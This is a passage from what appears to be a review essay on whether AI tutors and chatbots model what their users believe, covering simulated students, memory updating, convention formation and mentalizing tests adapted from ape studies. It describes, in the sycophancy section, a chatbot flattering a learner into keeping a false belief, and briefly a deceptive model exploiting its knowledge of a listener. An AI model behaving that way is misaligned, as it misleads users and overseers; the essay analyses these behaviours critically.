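The last column is the rate for the right misconception minus the average of the other two rates. A student who always gave up the mistake when the feedback addressed it, and never otherwise, would score 1. The models that were best at solving problems scored closest to zero.

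The comparison between the two kinds of specific feedback is a little unfair, because the researchers gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. Without the reason for answering 63, a model can't easily identify which feedback applies. The results from the last kind of feedback, which said only that the first answer was wrong, are more informative. GPT-OSS-120B then found the right answer 93% of the time, which no child who had never learned to borrow would do. Having the models explain their wrong answer before the feedback didn't solve the problem. Several gave explanations that fitted the misconception well, then abandoned it as soon as they got feedback.

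Do and colleagues trained models to be more selective. One small model's arithmetic score rose by 0.56 after it learned from examples of students who held on to a mistake until the feedback addressed it. Prompts alone had almost no effect.

The simulated student in *MisconceptDialogue* did know its misconception, and kept it when it wasn't tutored. It then passed only 6.6% of the new problems, compared with 98.1% when it wasn't playing a student with a misconception. But the study had no condition in which the tutor only told the student to try again, so these results don't show that the student needed the *right* tutoring. If most students had recovered after that too, the 80% success rates would be weak evidence of effective teaching.

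*AdaTutor* (2026) uses a simulated student with a written record of what it knows and believes, such as that "twice as many" means two more. After each message from the tutor, a language model updates the record, then writes the student's reply, during which the record can't change. KnowSim keeps a similar record. Such a record makes the student less likely to lose its misconception mid-reply, but a language model still judges whether the tutor's message was good enough to change the record, and it could change the record too easily.

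### Did adapting to the learner produce the gains?

Only ten of the 88 studies in Adak and colleagues' audit measured what real people had learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Several controlled trials did find gains, and Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can teach under the right conditions.

These gains don't show that the tutors had worked out what anyone misunderstood. In one of the trials, Greg Kestin and colleagues found in 2025 that students learned more from an AI tutor than from active learning in class. Working alone with a tutor can differ from class in pace, attention and material, and any of these differences could help without a diagnosis. Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari found in 2024 that students gained as much in maths from help written by ChatGPT as from help written by human tutors. But a clear hint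 about borrowing would help many children who get 182 − 125 wrong, whatever the reason for their mistake.

Other results were less favourable. Students found a tutoring system called Ruffle&Riley more engaging than reading, but didn't learn significantly more from it in the short term. Long-term access to Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, did not by itself lead students to use it for much real tutoring, which gave it little evidence of what they had misunderstood.

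The trial that best isolates the effect of adaptation took place in Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Angel Chung and colleagues report on 1,047 students from ten high schools who learned Python over about five months. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot. For one group, a program chose each practice problem based on an estimate of the student's state, while the other group worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group did better on a final exam taken without AI help.

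This is good evidence that adapting to learners can improve what they learn. But the program adapted only the choice of problems, and both groups used the same chatbot for explanations, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot detected anyone's misconceptions. A program can also choose a suitable problem without diagnosing a misconception. After a run of wrong answers, it could give the girl easier subtractions without identifying her rule. If none of them involved borrowing, she would get them all right and keep the rule.

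## What would it take for a person and an AI to adapt to each other?

In co-adaptation, a person and an AI each change how they behave based on their model of the other. A tutoring program that chooses easier problems after a wrong answer is an example of one-sided personalization, because it works even if the learner knows nothing about the program.

Suppose a man learning to play Quarto from a chatbot finds its answers too long and starts adding "in one sentence" to his questions. The answers get shorter, but they also skip the basics, as though he already knew the game. He then adds that he is a beginner, and from then on the answers are short and simple. He changed his questions as he learned how the chatbot responds, and what he revealed about himself changed its answers.

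*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) distinguishes the AI's model of the person from the person's model of the AI. It classifies 30 papers on AI systems that give people information. Only one of these systems used a model of the person and also updated the person's understanding of both their own task and the AI. Most changed only one side, as in model reconciliation, where the robot corrects the user's model and keeps its own.

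### What each side needs

The chatbot needs a model of the man that it can revise. If it kept treating him as a beginner because of his first message, it would still be explaining what a row is when he had moved on to strategy.

He also needs a picture of the chatbot that he can revise. If he wrongly assumes that it remembers last week's lesson, he may ask about "the other rule" and get a confident answer about the wrong one. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024), which explores such problems through invented stories about future AI agents, adds that each party needs some idea of how the other sees it. A chatbot that represented what he expects of it could take "the other rule" as a sign that he thinks it remembers the lesson, and tell him that it doesn't.

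Neither the person nor the AI can revise anything without signals of understanding from the other. Research on grounding gaps found that chatbots seldom ask for these signals. Chatbots also have to give such signals themselves. A chatbot that begins every reply with "I see what you mean" gives the person no way to tell when it has misread them. A paraphrase such as "You're asking who chooses the piece?" lets the person notice a misreading.

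When a signal shows that something has gone wrong, the person and the AI need a way to repair it. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how people do this. One person presents a description, and the two correct, expand or replace it until both accept it. In one example, a visitor mentions that he is staying until Monday, his friend checks that he means a week from tomorrow, and he confirms it. People usually accept a description just by continuing the conversation, so if nobody repairs a misunderstanding, both treat it as settled and build on it.

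### Remembering someone who has changed

If a person and a chatbot talk more than once, the chatbot also needs a memory that drops what is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tested this. In its opening example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, then months later writes, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday." The message doesn't mention cycling, but a chatbot that then suggests a route to work should no longer assume the user will cycle.

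The researchers wrote 400 such cases with the help of language models and had experts check them. They hid each pair of messages in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They then tested models on the change in three ways. The first was a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second was a loaded question that assumed the old fact was still true, such as "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" The third was an ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan, that mentioned neither the bicycle nor the leg.

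| | Direct question | Loaded question | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90% | 77% | 38% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ordinary models, with an average of 55%. When asked directly, it usually recognized that the old fact no longer held, but it mostly went along with questions that assumed the fact was still true. On direct questions, it scored 92% when both messages were about the same thing, such as living in Seattle and then setting up a flat in Portland, but 69% when one fact undermined another indirectly, as the broken leg does.

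Adding separate memory software often didn't help. One such system, LightMem, usually stored the new fact and could find it again. When the new fact arrived, the old one was among the three closest memories in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. To address this, the researchers' own prototype, CUPMEM, decides as soon as new information arrives whether to keep each related memory, replace it, or mark it as out of date or uncertain. That raised an old, small model's average score from 9% to 68%. The model still adapted to the change in only 38% of ordinary requests, so identifying a memory as out of date doesn't guarantee that the model will act on that information.

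The loaded questions may be too strict a test. Someone with a broken leg might want their bicycle ready for spring, and users know more about their own lives than a chatbot does. In many of these cases, the best reply would be to ask the user. The models in the table also date from the spring of 2026 or earlier.

Every successful explanation makes some of the explainer's notes about the listener out of date. For example, if a chatbot saved the note "thinks each Quarto player has separate pieces" and a lesson then corrected that misconception, the chatbot should not act on the note afterwards.

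### Descriptions that get shorter

In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment, people met most of these requirements at once. Two students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 cards of odd, angular figures. One, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They did this six times with the same figures in different orders. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's example of the pair who shortened a description to four words comes from this experiment.

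Both students had to adapt for this to work. The director had to learn which way of seeing a figure made sense to the matcher, and she had to learn what he meant by his shorthand. Four words that were enough for her might have meant nothing to anyone else. Researchers call such shorthand an ad hoc convention. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain it as the pair's attempt to keep their *joint* effort low, since a description that is quick to say but hard to understand only moves work from the speaker to the listener.

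Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested whether AI models do the same. A model described one of four similar pictures so that a listener, played by GPT-4, could pick it out, and each picture came up six times. None of the five models became more efficient without prompting. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on and kept introducing new words. The two weaker models mostly repeated themselves.

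As a listener, GPT-4 improved over the game much as people do, so it could follow someone else's shorthand without developing its own. The three stronger models produced conventions only when the researchers' prompt gave them the strategy for doing so: shorten the description every time, reuse earlier words, and stick with a description once it could not be shortened further.

These models are now old, and researchers have since trained the behaviour into others. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) took examples from television scripts, where characters often introduce something with a long phrase and then shorten it. They trained models to prefer the long phrase for the first mention and the short one for later mentions, so that a model wouldn't begin with a shorthand nobody had learned. In a word game, Google's Gemma then shortened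 its descriptions by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Meta's Llama shortened its descriptions by 14%, while people got theirs down to 17 characters.

That human figure leaves out over a third of the 200 players because they kept changing their descriptions. Hua and colleagues think these players misread the instructions. Even so, not every person settles on a convention in every game, and a fair test of a machine should allow for that.

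Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, did this training without human conversations by having one model describe a picture in four ways and another guess the picture from each description. Training then favoured the shortest successful description over longer or failed ones. When the trained model played with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over the game, while the listeners' success rose by 16%. By the last round, people responded faster to it than to models that had not learned to be brief.

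The reward had to include both success and brevity. Training for success alone made descriptions 7% longer over the game, and when the training rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener's accuracy was close to chance.

The listeners in this study adapted to the model, but it is harder to tell whether the model adapted to them. A model that had only learned to shorten its description each time a picture reappeared would produce much the same pattern with any listener. Replacing the listener halfway through would help settle this, because a model that keeps track of its partner should go back to the long description.

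Hua and colleagues point out that a speaker may also need to return to fuller language when the listener seems confused, but neither study trained a model to do this. A chatbot that had only learned to shorten its language would give a struggling learner its shortest answer the fourth time they asked the same question.

### Mutual theory of mind

Qiaosi Wang and Ashok Goel, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, have proposed a more general account of how people and AI systems could adapt to each other. In *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (2022), each party interprets the other's mind, gives feedback based on that interpretation, and revises it in response to the feedback it receives. *Congratulations to Dr. Qiaosi Wang on Her Ph.D. Defense* (2024), from AI-ALOE, a research institute for AI in adult education, summarizes the process in three stages: the AI forms an interpretation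 of the person, the person recognizes that interpretation, and the AI revises it.

The middle stage is the weak point in most chats because people have to guess what the system has inferred about them. Chen and colleagues' dashboard displayed these inferences, and one man learned from it why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. A chatbot could also state some of its inferences in the conversation. If it says "I'm assuming you've played Connect Four," a user who hasn't can correct it before an explanation depends on that assumption.

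User studies so far mostly cover how people adapt to the AI. Georgia Tech has used a virtual teaching assistant named Jill Watson to answer students' questions in online courses. *Toward Mutual Theory of Mind in Human AI Interaction* (Wang, Saha and colleagues, 2021) used surveys and language analysis to track students' perceptions of it over time. *AI-Powered Learning* (2020) reports earlier surveys in which students' views of its intelligence and human-likeness changed significantly, and cites this as a reason to give Jill Watson more flexible characteristics that suit those changing views. The surveys are evidence that people revise their picture of an AI as they use it, but not that the AI revised its picture of them.

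Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2024) apply the idea to teams of people and AI agents, where a change in the agent's behaviour affects what people infer and decide, and vice versa. This makes mutual adaptation hard to study, because when a team improves, the person may have learned to work around an agent that never updated its model of them.

### A model that teaches people about itself

Researchers usually study how a language model works by examining it from outside, for example with probes. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose having the model teach a person about itself over several turns of conversation, which they call agentic interpretability. It develops a model of what the person knows and uses that to help them build a better mental model of the language model.

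Chess grandmasters have already learned new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. In one example, Kim and colleagues imagine a version that can hold a conversation. If it found that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positions, it could choose puzzles just beyond what she could solve alone and introduce an unfamiliar idea step by step.

They argue that a system without a model of its user would have to rely on luck or very long answers, and that its users would have to keep reminding it what they don't know. This claim is probably too strong for simple subjects, where a standard explanation helps most beginners. It is more plausible for ideas that no human teacher knows yet, since those have no standard explanation.

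No experiment has tested the proposal, and Kim and colleagues raise several objections to it themselves. The user's replies are part of the method, which makes it hard to compare two ways of explaining while holding everything else constant. A person who gets a different explanation asks a different question, so the two conversations diverge. People also differ in what they know and how they like to learn, and models can respond very differently to small changes in wording.

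Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for quick tests, and testing real people on how well they can predict a model's behavior. For example, a user could discuss with a model what it considers a good answer, then predict how it would rate answers she hasn't seen. Prediction is a sensible test because a user can't pass it merely by feeling well informed. Using language models in place of people is more doubtful. Models playing struggling students often solved the problem without useful help, and a model playing a user might predict another model well only because the two are similar.

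The other main objection is that a model might not cooperate. A deceptive model could use its knowledge of the listener to make a false account of itself more convincing. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may be the wrong tool in that case, and recommend direct inspection where the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while changing its internal activity, then checking whether its explanations match the effects. That might expose a lie, but only if the researchers can already interpret what they change.

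Even a cooperative model may describe itself inaccurately. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little insight into why they do well at some things and badly at others, much as native speakers can use grammar rules they can't state. A clear and well-taught explanation could therefore still give a user the wrong picture of the model.

### What people read into an explanation

People can also form a wrong picture of an AI from a correct explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026) studied this through interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. The AI in the study scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation was a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Another was a set of curves showing how the score would change if a single factor changed.

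The participants correctly read what the explanations showed, but made mistakes when they used them to answer other questions. One saw that three factors had lowered the score and concluded that the applicant should increase them. But if having four loans lowers someone's score, a fifth won't necessarily raise it. All nine took the shape of the curves as a sign of how important each factor had been, which the curves can't show.

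The researchers then gave them the missing information, first on a dashboard that showed all the explanations side by side, and then through a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. Neither reliably corrected the misreadings. Some people thought the new explanation confirmed their mistaken reading, and others ignored it. The chatbot answered people's questions but didn't correct the false beliefs that had prompted them.

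Xuan and colleagues therefore built a different chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It compares each question with what the explanation on the screen can show. If someone looking at the curves asks which factor matters most, it explains why the curves can't answer that, then provides a chart that can. The chatbot treats the question as evidence of what the person believes, as the human explainer did when her listener asked why he should give away a winning piece.

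In an online experiment, 316 people saw one type of explanation, either alone or with one of two chatbots. They then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. For some questions the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognized this.

| | Chart of factors | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
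| Chatbot that also gave a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full Navigator also improved people's answers to questions they *could* answer from the explanation, from 67.6% to 80.4% for the chart. So they didn't score higher simply by choosing "cannot tell" more often; they must have become better at recognizing which questions they could answer. This is good evidence that a conversation can correct a person's understanding of an AI's explanation, at least long enough to pass a test straight afterwards.

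The experiment doesn't show that the Navigator works better than an ordinary chatbot, because Xuan and colleagues tried the ordinary one only in the nine interviews. People with either chatbot also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with ten for people with the explanation alone. The Navigator recognizes misreadings with the help of a list that the researchers wrote in advance, based partly on those interviews. It doesn't keep a model of each person, so people adapt to the explanation more than the chatbot adapts to them.

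### Agreeing with the listener

A system can model a person's beliefs to correct them or to agree with them. Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful to them. A sycophantic chatbot may be very sensitive to its listener, and needs to be in order to flatter them well.

Suppose the man learning Quarto writes, "I've got three tall pieces in a row, so I'm one move from winning!" That would be a good position in Connect Four, but in Quarto either player can finish the row, and his opponent will place the next piece, which he has to choose. From his message, a chatbot could infer that he thinks a row belongs to whoever builds it, that he got the idea from Connect Four, and that he is proud of the move.

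If the goal is for him to understand, the chatbot can use all of this to ask, "What happens if the piece you hand me now is tall?" He works it out and writes, "Oh. You'd finish the row." The chatbot removes the old belief from its model of him and asks which pieces he can still hand over safely. He answers that only short ones are safe, which shows he can now use the idea.

If the chatbot's goal is to please him, it uses the same model to choose a different reply: "Great move, you're so close!" He hands over a tall piece, loses, and writes that he was unlucky. The chatbot adds to its model that he blames luck, and agrees with him. Its model of him was accurate throughout, but he still thinks the row was his.

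In terms of Rohlfing and colleagues' sketch, a flatterer closes the gap between the goal and the listener's estimated understanding by changing the goal to match what the listener already understands, which leaves nothing to explain.

The man's assumption that the chatbot would correct him if he were wrong makes this worse, because he takes its praise as evidence that he is right and checks less. Each has adapted to the other, and their conversation keeps getting smoother. The problem would not show up in his satisfaction or in a test of whether the chatbot's replies vary with his beliefs, because the chatbot would pass that test.

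People may well reward chatbots for agreeing with them. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI left people less inclined to make up after a quarrel, yet they still liked it better and trusted it more. If developers train a chatbot on which replies people prefer, it may learn to use what it infers about a user to agree with them.

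To study how a sycophantic style affects how each side sees the other, Yan and colleagues ran 23,400 conversations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. They measured how often each party treated itself or the other as having a mind. Instructions to be sycophantic made the assistant write far more often as though it had thoughts and feelings of its own, but did not change how often the simulated users treated it as having a mind.

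Real users might react differently. The results depended heavily on which model played the user. For example, giving the simulated user an anxious need for closeness raised the share of messages that treated the assistant as having a mind by between two and 24 percentage points. The study is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence about people, and Yan and colleagues present it that way.

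Chao and colleagues' loaded questions may point to a related weakness in current systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro went along with outdated facts that it could recognize. It may have deferred to the user or simply failed to check, and their test doesn't distinguish the two. Neither their study nor Yan and colleagues' measured whether people understand an explanation less well when replies are agreeable.

Researchers could test whether a chatbot adapts to its users or just agrees with them by giving it two users with opposite mistakes. One might think that making three in a row in Quarto is nearly a win, and the other that it is always a blunder because the opponent plays next. Good explanations would start in different places and use different examples, but both users should learn that either player can finish the row and that the outcome depends on which pieces are left to hand over. A sycophantic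 chatbot would tell the first user that making three in a row was brilliant and the second that it was a mistake.

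## What evidence would separate mentalizing from pattern matching?

A chatbot could clear up a user's confusion with the same reply whether it worked out what the user believes or followed a rule about what confused people write. Researchers who study chimpanzees have argued about the same problem since the late 1970s, and some of their solutions also apply to machines.

### What a chimpanzee knows about its rival

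In an experiment by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room while someone hid food between them. The low-ranking chimpanzee went for the food more often when its rival had not been able to watch. A natural conclusion is that the low-ranking chimpanzee knew what its rival had seen.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, point out that a low-ranking chimpanzee could rely on a rule about visible behaviour, avoiding food that a dominant animal was facing when it was hidden. The experimenters had tried to exclude such rules by swapping the rival, so that one dominant chimpanzee watches someone hide the food but a different one comes through the door. The low-ranking chimpanzee is bolder with the new rival, as though it knew that this rival hadn't seen the food. But it might just expect animals to go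 for the food only if they were present when it was hidden.

Povinelli and Vonk think that more controls of this kind will never settle the matter. A chimpanzee has to infer what another animal has seen from something visible, such as which way that animal was facing. Any chimpanzee that makes this inference has noticed the visible fact, and could have predicted the other animal's behaviour from that fact alone. Mentalizing isn't the simpler explanation either, because it requires both the visible fact and the inference.

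The argument applies equally to chatbots. A chatbot can tell that a user is confused only from the conversation, and whatever reveals the confusion could also trigger the right reply directly.

Animals can also learn a new rule during the test itself. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, describes a 1990 experiment in which Povinelli and two colleagues had chimpanzees choose between cups that two people pointed to. One person had been in the room when the food went into a cup, and the other had not and was guessing. Two chimpanzees learned to follow the person who had been there. Next, both people stayed in the room, but the guesser had a bag over his head. The chimpanzees preferred the person without the bag over 30 trials, but did no better than chance in the first five. They had probably learned from the rewards to avoid the person with the bag, rather than understanding that he couldn't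 see.

### The goggles test

In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998), Heyes proposed an experiment in which the animal has had no chance to learn the relevant rule. Researchers now call it the goggles test, and it has three stages:

1. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. It can see through one pair but not the other. The red pair is see-through for half of the chimpanzees and the blue pair for the rest. From a distance only the rims differ, and the chimpanzee never sees anyone else wear the goggles.
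2. The chimpanzee learns to take advice about where food is from a person who stayed in the room while someone hid it, rather than from a person who left.
3. Both people now stay, each wearing a different pair of goggles, and each points to a container. The researchers don't consistently reward either choice, so the chimpanzee can't learn a rule about rims in the way it could learn one about bags.

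A chimpanzee that follows the person in the see-through goggles has never had a chance to learn how people in red or blue rims behave, so it seems to have used its own experience of the goggles to infer what that person could see. Povinelli and Vonk describe a version with buckets and say that any such test must use an arbitrary cue, and that the animal must never have seen how others behave in connection with it.

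In 2011, psychologists adapted the idea for 36 infants aged 18 months. Half of the infants got to know an opaque blindfold, and the other half got to know a trick blindfold that looked the same but was see-through. They all watched the same video, in which a woman puts on a blindfold and a puppet then takes a toy out of a box. An eye tracker recorded where the infants looked when she was about to reach for the toy. Of the 18 who knew the opaque blindfold, 14 looked first to the side where she had last seen the toy, as though they expected her to be wrong. Only six of the other 18 did. Since the woman behaved identically in both cases, a rule about her behaviour alone can't explain the difference.

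*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes first watched an experimenter hold food and other objects behind a cloth barrier. For some apes the barrier was see-through from close up, and for the others it was opaque. They then saw a video in which an ape-like character hides an object in one of two boxes while an actor watches. The actor goes behind the barrier, and the character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The actor then returns and reaches between the two boxes for six seconds.

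Only 30 of the apes looked at either box during those six seconds. Apes that had found the barrier opaque spent more of that time looking at the original box than apes that had found it see-through (p = 0.033). However, the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. Kano and colleagues also summarize earlier goggles tests, in which chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from a person whose visor they knew to be see-through, but when stealing food from a competitor, they chose the food behind the screen they knew to be opaque.

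These results are encouraging but fragile, and the infants' results may be more fragile. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), a team that included two of the original task's designers, repeated the looking task on which the blindfold video was modelled. They tested 160 two-year-olds, of whom 49 met the conditions for the main analysis, and 22 of those looked first to the correct side, which is no better than chance. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a project across many laboratories, 703 adults looked differently depending on whether the person they were watching knew something, but 521 toddlers did not show the predicted difference. Neither study used the trick blindfolds, so neither directly contradicts the infant result, but they make it doubtful that toddlers'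 glances reliably measure what they expect someone to do.

The philosopher Robert Lurz and the psychologist Josef Perner have each also raised an objection in principle. An ape might learn only that one barrier is transparent and the other is not. It could then apply a rule it already knows, that others go after things when nothing opaque stands between those things and their eyes. That ape would pass the test without any notion of seeing as a mental state.

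Heyes accepts that this is possible, but says nobody has independent evidence that animals think about transparency in this way. Researchers can always invent one more rule to explain a result. She thinks they should take a rule seriously only if there is evidence for it, or at least a practical way to look for some. That seems sensible, and most of science works this way, but it means that passing the goggles test makes mentalizing more likely without proving it.

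The philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that Povinelli and Vonk's proposal is open to their own criticism. She would rather test whether animals look for an explanation when somebody behaves oddly. This test is less promising for language models, because their training text is full of explanations of odd behavior.

### The same answers or the same computation

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that researchers disagree about whether these models have a theory of mind partly because they mean different things by the term. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others mean that it reaches those answers by the same computation. A stronger claim is that this computation works like a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, which the model runs backwards to infer someone's beliefs from their actions.

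Hu and colleagues worry that language models can start passing tests of mentalizing without reasoning any better, a problem they call "training away". Researchers publish a story that a model fails on, the developers include it in the next update, and the model then passes. Writing new stories helps only briefly if the model keeps being trained on them. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing openly available models, which stay the same from one test to the next.

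They also compare theory-of-mind tests to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognizes itself. An engineer could build a robot that touches its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognized itself or that the test is worthless for animals.

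General knowledge can also produce a correct answer. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because people keep forks there. Similarly, a chatbot that corrects the most common misunderstanding of Quarto will often address a mistake a beginner has actually made, even if it has learned nothing about that beginner.

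Hu and colleagues want researchers to test for the computation behind mentalizing. One way is to train a model on one situation and test it on another that follows the same principle. For example, the model might be trained on someone saving effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, then tested on whether it predicts that someone will go through a hole in a barrier instead of walking round it.

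Psychologists don't agree on how people infer mental states. People may reason backwards from behavior using a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go more directly from what they observe to a mental state. Hu and colleagues allow that people sometimes multiply by recalling stored answers, and human tutors often follow a script. An explainer can meet a more modest requirement, which is to estimate what this listener understands, revise that estimate when the evidence changes, and use it in deciding what to explain. A system could do all this in a very different way from a person.

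### Five tests for an explainer

Each of the following tests blocks a way of explaining well without such an estimate. The examples are invented.

The goggles test has a fairly close equivalent for chatbots, in which two listeners write the same words but know different things. Suppose a chatbot can send messages over two channels, amber and violet. It first receives some messages itself, and those on violet always arrive with the second half missing. It then teaches Quarto to two learners, one on each channel, and puts the rule about sharing the pieces in the second half of a message. Both learners reply, "OK, what's next?" The chatbot should repeat the rule for the learner on violet and move on with the other. The colours should swap roles in half of the trials, as with the rims of the goggles.

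A chatbot can't pass by recognizing how confused people write, because neither learner has written anything confused. But a version of Lurz's objection still applies, because the chatbot may only have kept a list of the sentences that got through, without representing what a learner who missed one would believe about the game.

Testing a chatbot with misleading cues about a learner's expertise would show whether it relies on stereotypes. Suppose it is teaching Quarto to two learners. One writes like a tournament chess player but mentions in passing that he plans to keep his best piece for himself, which the rules don't allow. The other misspells half her words but correctly describes how to trap an opponent. A chatbot that judges expertise by writing style will explain too little to the first learner and too much to the second.

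If the chatbot gets both right, it isn't simply matching its explanation to the learner's vocabulary. It might still be following a crude rule, such as distrusting anyone who uses jargon. To rule that out, the researchers would need to include some experts who write like experts. Even then, the chatbot might just have learned that remarks about the game are a better cue than style.

Testing chatbots on a new subject would keep them from relying on familiar mistakes. Books and websites describe the mistakes beginners usually make with fractions, so a chatbot can correct these without working out which one a learner has made. Researchers could invent a game, keep it unpublished, and teach people different faulty versions of its rules. They would then know what each person wrongly believed, and the game could not have been in any chatbot's training data.

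A chatbot that found and corrected these beliefs could not be recalling a list of them, though it might use general knowledge, for example that beginners carry over rules from games they already know. A failure would be harder to interpret because the chatbot might not have understood the game, so the researchers would first have to check that it could play.

The system's estimate of the listener's beliefs also has to change when those beliefs do. Suppose a learner thinks that the light pieces belong to one Quarto player and the dark ones to the other. Halfway through the lesson, he mentions that he has seen each player at the next table place both light and dark pieces. He never says that he has changed his mind, but he probably has, and a chatbot that still corrects him is using an outdated estimate of what he believes.

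Because this event is indirect, a chatbot that revises its picture of a user only when the user announces a change would fail. For comparison, another learner should mention watching a game of chess, since a chatbot that dropped its notes after any news would otherwise pass. Passing would still not show whether the chatbot had represented a change of belief or had used a general signal that some information was out of date.

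All four of these tests rely on what the chatbot writes. To find out whether an estimate of the listener causes the explanation, researchers have to change the estimate itself. They would find the internal activity that represents this learner's belief about the pieces and change it from "separate" to "shared", without changing the conversation. If the estimate causes the explanation, the chatbot should stop correcting that belief and explain everything else as before. A random change of the same size should not have this effect.

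Passing the internal test would rule out an estimate of the listener that the model doesn't use. It would not show that the estimate is accurate, because a chatbot could act on a wrong estimate. So the internal test is most useful for a chatbot that has already passed some of the other tests.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose researchers teach an invented game to ten pairs of learners, and the two learners in each pair have different false beliefs. They count the chatbot as adapting if it explains the right thing to both. Say that a mentalizer would adapt in 90% of these novel pairs and a pattern matcher in 30%, and that the chatbot adapts in eight of the ten. To find out how strongly this favours mentalizing, divide the probability of the result for a mentalizer by its probability for a pattern matcher:

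(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.3⁸ × 0.7²) = 3⁸ / 7² = 6,561 / 49 ≈ 134

The result favours the mentalizer by about 134 to 1. Every pair in which the chatbot adapts multiplies the odds by three, and every pair in which it doesn't divides them by seven, so the evidence changes quickly with the score:

| Pairs in which the chatbot adapts | Result favours | By about |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | Mentalizer | 2,800 to 1 |
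| 8 of 10 | Mentalizer | 134 to 1 |
| 7 of 10 | Mentalizer | 6 to 1 |
| 6 of 10 | Pattern matcher | 3 to 1 |
| 5 of 10 | Pattern matcher | 69 to 1 |

Now suppose the pairs concern fractions, and the pattern matcher has read so much about them that it also adapts 90% of the time. Each result is then equally likely under both explanations, so even another thousand familiar pairs would not favour either one.

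The probability that the chatbot mentalizes depends on both the ratio of 134 to 1 and how likely mentalizing seemed beforehand. Someone who had thought pattern matching ten times as likely should now favour mentalizing by about 13 to 1.

Most of the uncertainty is in the assumption that a pattern matcher would adapt in 30% of novel pairs. If a cleverer one would adapt in 70%, a result of eight out of ten slightly favours the pattern matcher, by 1.2 to 1. Povinelli and Vonk's objection weakens the evidence in the same way, since anyone can imagine a rule that would have produced the result. Heyes's reply suggests using a rival that actually exists. For example, researchers could build a model that receives only each learner's latest message and measure how often it adapts.

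The calculation also assumes that the ten pairs are independent. If a chatbot could pass all ten by using a single rule, ten successes might be little stronger as evidence than one, or about 3 to 1.

### Winning without a model of the opponent

Researchers can check a model's view of another player more directly when that player is a program whose beliefs they can read. In October 2026, Xie, Zhao and Wilson tested language models on a two-option game of hide-and-seek in *Beyond Successful Play*. In each of a game's 50 rounds, both players choose at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse.

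Some opponents follow simple habits, such as repeating a choice that won and switching after a loss. Others keep an explicit estimate of what the language model will do next, and the more advanced ones also account for how the model learns. Xie and colleagues could therefore separately measure how well the model played, how well it forecast the opponent's next choice, and how accurately it reported what the opponent expected.

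A seeker can play well while knowing little about the opponent. The seeker should look in the shed whether the chance that the opponent will hide there is 51% or 95%, so a player who couldn't tell these situations apart would make the same choice in both.

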